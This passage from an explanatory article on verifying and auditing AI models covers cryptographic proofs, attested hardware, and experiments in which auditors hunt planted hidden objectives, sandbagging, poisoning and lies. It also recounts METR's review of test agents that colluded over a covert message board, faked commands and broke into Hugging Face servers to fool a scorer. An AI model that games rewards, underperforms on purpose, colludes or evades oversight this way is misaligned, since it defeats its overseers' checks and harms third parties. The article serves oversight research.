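| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | 141 MB |
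| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 s per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 | 17 s | 19 MB |

Generating a proof still takes much more computation than generating an answer. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software takes to process the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as much, but Solberg compared it with his own serving program, so the two ratios don't show which system is more efficient. He puts the cost of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

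Both systems also require the owner to replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds them, which makes an exact proof difficult. The whole-number version is a slightly different model, and Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. It scored 81.8% on a multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the original. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of FlashProve's test model matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. A company that serves the ordinary version therefore can't prove its answers with FlashProve's exact check, even if it is honest.

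Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other limits of FlashProve: a maximum of 1,024 tokens, no random choice of tokens, and a risk that the time taken to make a proof reveals something about the weights. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply, though Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed.

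*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which is independent of Anthropic despite its name, proposes proving random samples of the ordinary model's calculation, with a small allowance for rounding. This avoids the need for a whole-number version of the model, but at the default setting a company could skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. To guarantee detection when a tenth of the calculation is wrong, the method needs 2,073 samples instead of 315, which takes about 6.6 times as much work. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. Song also hasn't yet completed the argument that this version keeps everything secret.

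A customer who accepts a proof still has to trust the software that checks it. In April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits made a proof that appeared to beat Google's published result on a quantum circuit. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had no better circuit and had exploited bugs in Google's code. Anthropic reduced this risk by writing a second, slower checker in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Anthropic's fast checker agreed with the Lean version in every test, but the company doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the fast code all describe the same system.

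### Hardware that reports what it is running

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer. It encrypts its memory, so even the person who runs the machine shouldn't be able to read or change what happens inside. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the loaded program and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract, producing a signed report called an attestation. A customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of a program whose source is public. The program can then hash the weights it receives and include that hash in a further attestation.

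*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Amazon's cloud servers. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU. Moving from the GPU to an ordinary processor therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and adding protection roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the total overhead to about fivefold.

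The main objection is that customers have to trust the manufacturer. Someone who stole its signing keys could falsely attest that a program ran. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack protected environments, such as observing timing and other side effects or giving the chip false information about where data is in memory. Song adds that the method limits a company to particular chips, which excludes some of the processors that large AI companies use.

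Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. This makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. If each of three products independently had a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that an attacker could forge all three attestations would be about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one product would expose the weights would be about 14%.

### From the audit in March to the hospital in June

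The design by Schnabl and colleagues can connect the auditor's test to the hospital's answers:

1. The company publishes c, the commitment to its weights.
2. A protected environment starts from a public program, creates an encryption key and attests to both.
3. The company encrypts its weights with this key and sends them in. The auditor does the same with her questions and scoring program, so the company can't train the model on the questions.
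4. The environment checks that the weights match c, runs the test and releases only the score, with an attestation that links it to the weights and the test.
5. In June, another environment loads the weights, checks them against c and answers the hospital's question. It attests to the weights, question, answer and score together.

In the last step, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the hardware. The auditor should then test the whole-number version in March, because the hospital will use that version.

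| Step | What it establishes | Whom or what the hospital must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The company can't change the file without changing c | The hash function and the public log |
| Audit in secure hardware | This file got this score on this test | The manufacturer, the people who checked the public program, and the auditor's choice of questions |
| Answer from secure hardware | This file produced this answer | The manufacturer and the public program |
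| Answer with a zero-knowledge proof | The company has this file, and it gives this answer | The cryptography and the checking software |

The hospital should also insist that the commitment cover more than the weights, because a new system prompt could make the same weights favour Halden. Solberg therefore requires that the customer receive the full text that entered the model, including the system prompt. A company that wants to keep its prompt secret could commit to the prompt and use a proof that doesn't reveal it.

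Compression causes another problem because the compressed file has a different code from the original. Schnabl and colleagues let the environment compress the model and attest that the compressed file came from the original. They treat an audit of the compressed copy as a valid approximation for the original. That seems too generous, and a hospital that uses the original should have test results for it. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on a knowledge test and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though part of the gap came from other settings.

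### Proofs about training

To prove the claim "it was not trained on these records", the company could commit to its training data D and prove that its published training procedure turns D into the weights W. It would then prove that the hospital's letters are not in D. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which works in these two stages and lets auditors request other calculations on the committed data and weights.

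The second stage can be fairly simple if the hospital only wants to find exact copies. The company hashes every document to produce a code, then sorts the codes. If a letter's code begins with 4c7, but codes beginning with 4c1 and 4d0 are next to each other in the list, the letter isn't among the documents. The company must also prove that it sorted the list correctly. Changing one comma in a letter would change its code, so a realistic search has to allow for small changes.

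Proving how a model was trained is harder than proving its answers. As a rule of thumb, training takes about three times as many operations per token as answering. If each operation took as long to prove as in Sable, proving the training of a model with 32 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would take one GPU more than 20,000 years, or 10,000 GPUs about two. Existing systems work with much smaller networks. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a system called zkDL takes under a second to prove one training step on 64 examples for a network with 10 million weights. According to the same paper, such proofs reveal the training procedure, which companies often consider a trade secret.

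Proofs of training are closer to practical use for simpler models. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies them to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees to make predictions from tables of data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles language models with up to 13 billion weights in about 131 seconds, but it proves that the committed weights predict a public text with a stated accuracy, not how the model was trained. A hospital could not use this proof to find out whether its letters were in the training data.

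Even a complete proof depends on the inputs the company chose. The company could start training from an older model that had already learned the letters, or include summaries of them written by another model in D. Requiring the proof to begin with random weights would rule out the older model, but no search for the letters' original wording would find the summaries.

A proof of training also shows only that a certain procedure can produce the weights, not that the company used it. In the earlier example of two identical training runs, one grader could see the reasoning text but ignored it. A company that used that grader could repeat the training with one that can't see the text, get the same weights, and truthfully prove that blind grading can produce them. Verifying how the original run was graded would require commitments or attestations made during that run.

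### Why an owner would bother

An owner that adopts these tools pays for extra computing and can no longer change its model unnoticed. Anthropic has released FlashProve's code, but UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to use it. According to Ticong, the repository describes the code as an unmaintained research project.

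Secure hardware has better prospects because it also protects the owner. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to better protect model weights and users' data. A company that already uses it for this could offer attestations at little extra cost. Proofs may appeal to companies that want to reassure customers or regulators. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as suggesting that proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

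A regulator could reduce the computation needed by requesting proofs for only a random sample of answers, chosen after the company has sent them. With FlashProve's overhead, proving one answer in 1,000 would increase GPU time by about 7% to 9%. If the company had used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, it would have only about a 1% chance of passing 44 checks. But the company would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone, because it couldn't know which answers the regulator would choose.

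### What a valid proof leaves open

Every check in the hospital example could succeed while the assistant secretly favours Halden. If no question in the March test revealed the preference, the attestation would accurately report a good score. In June the hospital would have proof that its advice came from the file the auditor tested, but the advice would still be biased. A model that detects tests and behaves differently during them would also pass.

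South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, propose packaging test results as certificates that anyone can check without the weights. Such a certificate prevents a company from inventing its score, but it is no better evidence that the model is safe than an honest report of the same test.

These tools let auditors use white-box methods on private models. The auditor who suspects a preference for Halden could send her probe and her 400 questions into the protected environment and receive only the AUROC. She could also run an ablation there and receive only the change in recommendations. The results would be as informative as if she had the weights on her own computer, but the probe might still have detected the spelling of the product names.

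Open-ended investigation is harder with proofs and secure hardware. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 reveals less than seven bits about the model, so the owner can safely release it. An auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for needs to read activations, follow up odd results and write new experiments, and each of these gives her more information about the weights. Owners may prefer to let her do that work on their premises, under supervision.

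## Experiments that vary the auditor's access

If researchers give auditors different access to the same model and compare the results, they can estimate how much each source of opacity matters. Suppose auditors find a hidden behaviour in 30% of attempts when they can only send questions, and in 70% when they have every file. Then

cost of withholding = 70% − 30% = 40 percentage points

remaining difficulty = 100% − 70% = 30 percentage points

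The remaining difficulty would measure architectural opacity, or at least how far current tools are from overcoming it. This interpretation assumes that the groups of auditors differ only in their access and that each group uses its access well.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues tested auditors on the model they had trained to seek high scores from automated graders and to conceal this. They invented 52 errors that such graders supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing these errors. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned to seek high scores in general.

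Four teams who knew none of this looked for the objective. Three received the weights and a sample of the training data, in which one text in 10,000 described the invented errors. The fourth team, all researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Through a feature in a sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
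| 2 | Weights and data | By questioning the model, then through a feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | By questioning the model, then searching the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | It did not find the objective | Over 70 |

Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure alone doesn't show which one mattered. Comparing it with Team 3 helps, because Team 3 had the weights but in practice only queried the model. It wrote the opening of the model's private notes, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and had the model continue the text hundreds of times. Some continuations mentioned graders or an Oxford study, the fictional source of the 52 errors, and searching the data for these terms would have found the documents directly. The team actually found them slightly sooner, through a fictional person's name that happened to recur in the data.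 The main difference between Teams 3 and 4 was therefore the training data.

An auditor might have succeeded without the model. When Marks and colleagues searched the data for texts similar in meaning to a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, one of the documents ranked 20th out of about 4.5 million texts.

They are confident that Team 4 could have succeeded, because the model describes the Oxford study in detail when asked about it by name. The team came close when it asked the model to rate its own tendency to please people and got an average answer of 8.5 out of 10. But without the data, the team could not rule out simpler explanations, such as the builder having trained each odd habit directly.

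Withheld access was the main obstacle in this case because the training data described the hidden objective in plain English. Normally, though, the claim "it has no hidden objective" fails the disclosure test.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Information about the errors was harder to extract from this model. When Marks and colleagues had their model continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant, it revealed information about the errors in 11.4% of attempts. The same method almost never worked on the new model.

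The researchers did find a feature inside the model that was active both when the model exploited an error, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, and when it read the documents about the errors. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology texts, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They did not run a game with uninformed auditors, so nobody knows whether the feature would have helped them.

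### An automated auditor with 13 sets of tools

The original game is weak statistical evidence that access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be Team 4. If auditors succeed 75% of the time with full access and 25% without it, researchers would need about a dozen teams in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically clear result, and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

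An AI agent can repeat an audit without remembering the last one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or through conversations demonstrating it. They also used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess.

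The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it named ten suspected behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three ways to control the raw text: starting the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
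| The same three, with another AI model preparing many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

(In a blog summary, Sheshadri and colleagues put the success rate for chat alone at about 37%.)

White-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly 4 points.

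The largest gain in the blog summary came with a model that criticised proposals to regulate AI. The agent never found this behaviour through chat alone, but found it in 88% of runs with an activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations. The paper's figures are nearly the same, at 1 run out of 16 without the oracle and 14 with it. The agent also found the behaviour in 15 runs out of 16 with two of the black-box tools that had prepared inputs, so access to the activations was not essential.

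With another model, only black-box tools helped. This model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write messages as a user, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim itself and discovered the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

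The experiment does not show that auditors can do without the weights. It compared tools one at a time, but an auditor with the weights can use all of them. She should do at least as well as she would with only the best black-box tool, and nobody measured how much better she would do by combining that tool with an oracle.

The successful black-box tools also require more than an ordinary chat window. The owner has to let the auditor start the model's answer, write as the user or remove the chat format. If the owner refuses, the auditor can use only the methods that succeeded in about 36% of runs.

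### From evidence to verdict

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on a model and asked an AI judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test did not help the agent.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text, it never did so. This explains much of the difference between the second and third rows of the table. The agent had the same access to the model in both rows, but preparing the plain-text inputs for it raised its success rate by 23 points.

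Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's transcripts asked the model only about a third as many questions of their own, and many of those questions followed up ideas from the transcripts. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

Sometimes the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion or no conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never uncovered the cheating. Another model became increasingly cheerful during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

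All these failures would count as remaining difficulty under the formula at the start of this section, even though the tools could show everything hidden in the network. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it to depend less on having its inputs prepared. AuditBench also gave the agent no access to the training data. For half of the models, this data would have made the task much easier because it consisted largely of documents describing the hidden behaviour.

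### Models that score below their ability

Human auditors have trouble judging evidence too. A model is sandbagging if it conceals its true abilities, for example by doing badly on a test it could pass. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team had to identify the sandbaggers.

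The auditing team first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes to the activations. It then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models.

| Model | Truth | Verdict before fine-tuning | Verdict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Normal | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | Wrong | Right |
| Maple | Normal | Wrong | Right |
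| Oak | Sandbagging | Right | Wrong |
| Yew | Normal | Wrong | Wrong |

The team got one model right before fine-tuning and two after. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. In its first report, the team wrote that only Cedar should be released.

These results don't compare black-box with white-box access, because the team already had the weights in the first phase. In the second phase the team was also allowed to train the models, but it had more time and the experience of the first phase as well. With only five models, an improvement of one correct verdict could easily be luck.

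The researchers later found that fine-tuning on a single correct solution to a task was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance on that task. The team caught Cedar this way, but it ran out of time to try the method on the task where Oak was sandbagging, and it never fine-tuned Yew. The team had the access it needed to catch both sandbaggers. It might still have misjudged some of the normal models, because fine-tuning sometimes improved their scores too.

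The probes had also pointed to Cedar in the first phase. But they raised false alarms on normal models, and the team did not trust them over its own reading of the answers. Neither Marks and colleagues' game nor AuditBench included a model without a planted behaviour, so their success rates do not show how often auditors would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none. In AuditBench, an agent could name nine behaviours that the model did not have and still succeed if the tenth was correct.

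### Trading access for data

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) separately varied the auditor's access, data and compute. Access ranged from a model's final output to its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the size of the small network that the auditor trains to reach a verdict. They measured the auditor's performance for each combination, which let them work out how much of one resource could replace another.

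Whether more queries or more access helped the auditor more depended on the claim being checked. In one task, the auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as men and women applying for a loan. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. For this task, an owner could keep the hidden layers private and let the auditor send more queries.

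*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changes a model's activations and checks whether its predictions change. This method often found substantial bias where an ordinary test of inputs and outputs found little. That seems to contradict the previous study's result, but the two studies measured different things. Two groups can receive the same average prediction even though the model treats particular people differently because of their group. Another black-box test, which varied the inputs in a different way, also revealed the bias. The auditor could therefore have found it without white-box access, though she might not have thought of the right test.

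In Goyal and colleagues' second task, the auditor had to detect manipulated answers. For example, a dishonest bank might receive an auditor's loan application and return the model's decision on a different one. An auditor who saw only the decisions did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, however many queries she sent. Averaged over different amounts of data and compute, the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing, bringing the AUROC to about 0.69. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and so retains more information about which application the model processed.

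This difficulty comes entirely from withheld access, since the bank knows which application it used. Fuller disclosure could raise the AUROC above 0.69, because even the highest level of access in this study did not include the weights. With the weights, the auditor could run the model on her own application and compare the results. A cryptographic proof would also establish the answer, without revealing the weights.

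Having other models for comparison can help an auditor more than access to the hidden layers. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) studies models "poisoned" with training examples that bias their answers on one task, which the auditor has to find among 141 candidates. On 108 poisoned models, a method that compared each model's token probabilities with those of the original, before fine-tuning, did better than two methods that compared internal states. Methods based on internal states always ranked the right task in the top three only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which she would rarely have unless the owner supplied them. The study calls its method black-box, but the method needs token probabilities, which count as grey-box access under Casper and colleagues' definitions.

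### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The auditor's network saw the question and the reply, but not the system prompt, and had to recognise the lies. The average AUROC was:

| Transcripts | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
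|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The 0.73 figure follows from the reported gain of about 0.17 from increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 without hidden layers. Raising the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs from one in ten to one in fifty.

A single hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. At least for this task, an owner worried about its secrets could give an auditor most of the benefit by showing only the last hidden layer. But the results varied between models. The AUROC from the text of the replies alone was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral's model, the only one where deeper layers kept adding information.

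The auditor also needs to know which transcripts contain lies before she can train her network. This is easy when she has ordered the model to lie, but a company can't supply labelled examples of lies it has never noticed.

When Goyal and colleagues tested the trained networks on other kinds of lies, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with all the hidden layers and the maximum amount of data. In one new situation, the model falsely denied knowing something after the user mentioned a harmful purpose. In another, it picked a different answer than it normally would, and the AUROC there was close to chance for two models (0.49 and 0.47).

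The networks may have partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, just as the probe for Halden's medicines might have learned their spelling. When the networks had access to hidden layers, more training examples made their results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse on average, probably because they fitted the lies in the training examples more closely.

This is a serious problem for anyone using such a detector to find a hidden objective, because nobody can supply examples of an undiscovered lie. Architectural opacity is probably part of the cause. If people could read the network, they might be able to find what different lies have in common without examples of each. But Goyal and colleagues trained their detectors on only one kind of lie, so the drop to 0.67 shows the limits of these particular detectors. A detector trained on several kinds might do better, and the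 researchers note that better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

### When more access makes the result worse

Extra access sometimes lowered performance, which would never happen to a perfect auditor because she could ignore anything that didn't help. The AuditBench agent did worse when it could steer a model towards honesty, and the lie detectors did worse on one kind of unfamiliar lie when they had access to hidden layers as well as token probabilities. In the sandbagging game, the auditors abandoned a correct verdict about Oak after gaining permission to fine-tune.

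The formulas for the effect of withholding access and for the remaining difficulty therefore need to account for how well the auditors worked. Suppose an ideal auditor with full access would succeed 90% of the time, but real auditors succeed only 70% of the time because they misread the evidence. The remaining difficulty would then appear to be 30 percentage points instead of 10. If the real auditors succeed 30% of the time with limited access, withholding access would appear to lower their success rate by 40 points. The drop for an ideal auditor could be larger or smaller, depending on how often she would succeed with limited access.

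The highest level of access also left out important material in three of the four main studies. AuditBench and the sandbagging game gave auditors no training data, and Goyal and colleagues gave them neither the data nor the weights. Withheld access may therefore explain some of what auditors missed in these experiments. Only the three successful teams in the hidden-objective game had both the weights and the training data, and that data happened to describe the answer.

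These experiments are better for showing that particular kinds of access help auditors check particular claims than for measuring architectural opacity. The evidence is strongest for manipulated answers, where more queries could not replace access to the model's internals. The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 suggests that access to training data can also be decisive, but there was only one team in each condition.

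### Planted behaviours, few teams and small models

All the hidden behaviours in these audits were planted, and the planting method affected the results. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and on these models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 points. Testing only the easier group would have made several tools look much more useful than they are on the harder one. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has acquired a hidden objective by accident.

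In a commentary on the sandbagging game, Taylor and Bloom give reasons why planted behaviours could be harder or easier to find than sandbagging a model chose itself. A model that chose to hold back would probably have to think about when to do so, and its reasoning text might reveal this, whereas a planted habit needs no such reasoning. On the other hand, a few training examples may remove a planted habit more easily than a goal the model developed on its own. They add that one auditing team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often such audits would succeed.

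The models in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks were also tiny, with five inputs and fewer than 900 weights each, so the auditor's network could be much larger than the model it examined. A fairness audit can probably rely on outputs for large models too, since this follows from how the researchers defined fairness. The amount each hidden layer added may not carry over to language models, because they have many more layers and no one knows in advance which ones contain the useful information.

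## What access auditors are given in practice

Auditors can see what an AI company withholds from the public only if the company agrees or the law requires it. Most of their access to the leading models has come through agreements, and Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments made under such agreements.

### Two ways to grade an audit

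The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. This can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each. They consider time as well as access to the model and information about it, because evaluators with too little time can't repeat a test or fix a faulty one. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest access periods in the proposal exceed 20 business days.

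| Level | What the auditor gets | When it might be suitable | What she could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box access, minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model | That the failures she found are real, and roughly how common they are on similar questions |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box access, substantial information | A significant jump in ability | Also how capable the model is, with more confidence, and whether the company's own results fit hers |
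| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box access, comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result | Also whether fine-tuning reveals a concealed ability, and where to look for a hidden objective |

The last column is an inference from what auditors can do with each kind of access. Even at AL3, an auditor could check the claim "it was not trained on these records" only if the comprehensive information included the training data itself, not just a description of it.

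Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much their conclusions depend on trusting the company. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), which they call the peak of current practice, an auditor mainly assesses one system and relies heavily on what the company tells her. They recommend this level for frontier developers in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. An AAL-2 auditor sees more private material, takes fewer statements on trust and can draw conclusions about risks across the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. An AAL-3 auditor would make even fewer assumptions, and an AAL-4 auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

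An audit can score high on one scale and low on the other. Someone with a complete set of weights may still have to rely on the company's claim that its service uses those weights. An AAL-4 audit would show that the company had hidden nothing important, but the model could still have an objective that the company didn't know about.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. For instance, a new system prompt could make a finding wrong within days.

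### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, issuing commands and reading the results.) OpenAI then let three researchers investigate at its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Goyal and colleagues call this the only outside investigation of the breach.

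METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

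OpenAI requested the last one. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, for which it supplied part of a set of about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had to wait until the third visit for a second set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for agents that had used a certain message board. The second set was much better evidence, because a search for signs of intrusion could miss agents that had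 read the board but taken no part in the attack.

The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to the test's designers, about 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. METR reconstructed what followed:

1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. In a shared store of software packages, some of them noticed traces of other agents, from which they were supposed to be isolated.
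2. On 8 July one agent started a message board there, using the names of folders as messages.
3. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But their reasoning text shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't actually set up such a check.
4. They looked for ways to fool the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and others hoped that records on the site would reveal how the scorer worked.
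5. On 11 July an agent found that uploading a malicious dataset made Hugging Face's server release unrelated data. Hundreds of others joined in, and that afternoon one of them got the server to run its own commands.

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands, where the agent appeared to run one command but another ran instead. The faked commands METR found were all small experiments.

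All the data behind these findings came from OpenAI, but METR was able to check whether transcripts were missing. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had left out many of the agents that wrote on the board, this check would probably have shown it. But a sample of 100 messages doesn't give a very precise figure. If METR had found transcripts for 98 of them, for example, the true share could still plausibly be as low as 93%. The copy of the board that OpenAI made on 20 July is another source of uncertainty, because agents had already gained administrator rights over the software that stored the board. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the record but couldn't rule it out.

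The researchers couldn't query the internal model that carried out most of the attack. Goyal and colleagues list this among the restrictions on the review, but according to METR's report, OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use the model either. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That is a reasonable precaution, but it prevented useful experiments, such as giving the model solvable tasks and counting how often it still joined an attack.

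The review also couldn't establish how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had wanted to study such questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledged that this work could take weeks or months.

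The review also relied on error-prone AI analysis, a problem that more access wouldn't have solved. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were examining. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in the analysis, though METR noticed no case of this.

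OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning text, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR said that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR took no payment beyond the credit, but it disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had affected its judgement while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how a less cautious team would have worded them.

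A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence by law. METR instead praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and supplying data during a busy period. Both views seem fair, because OpenAI gave more than it had promised but could have stopped after two days, which would have left the published account relying on a much poorer sample.

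### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. As a first step, he pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

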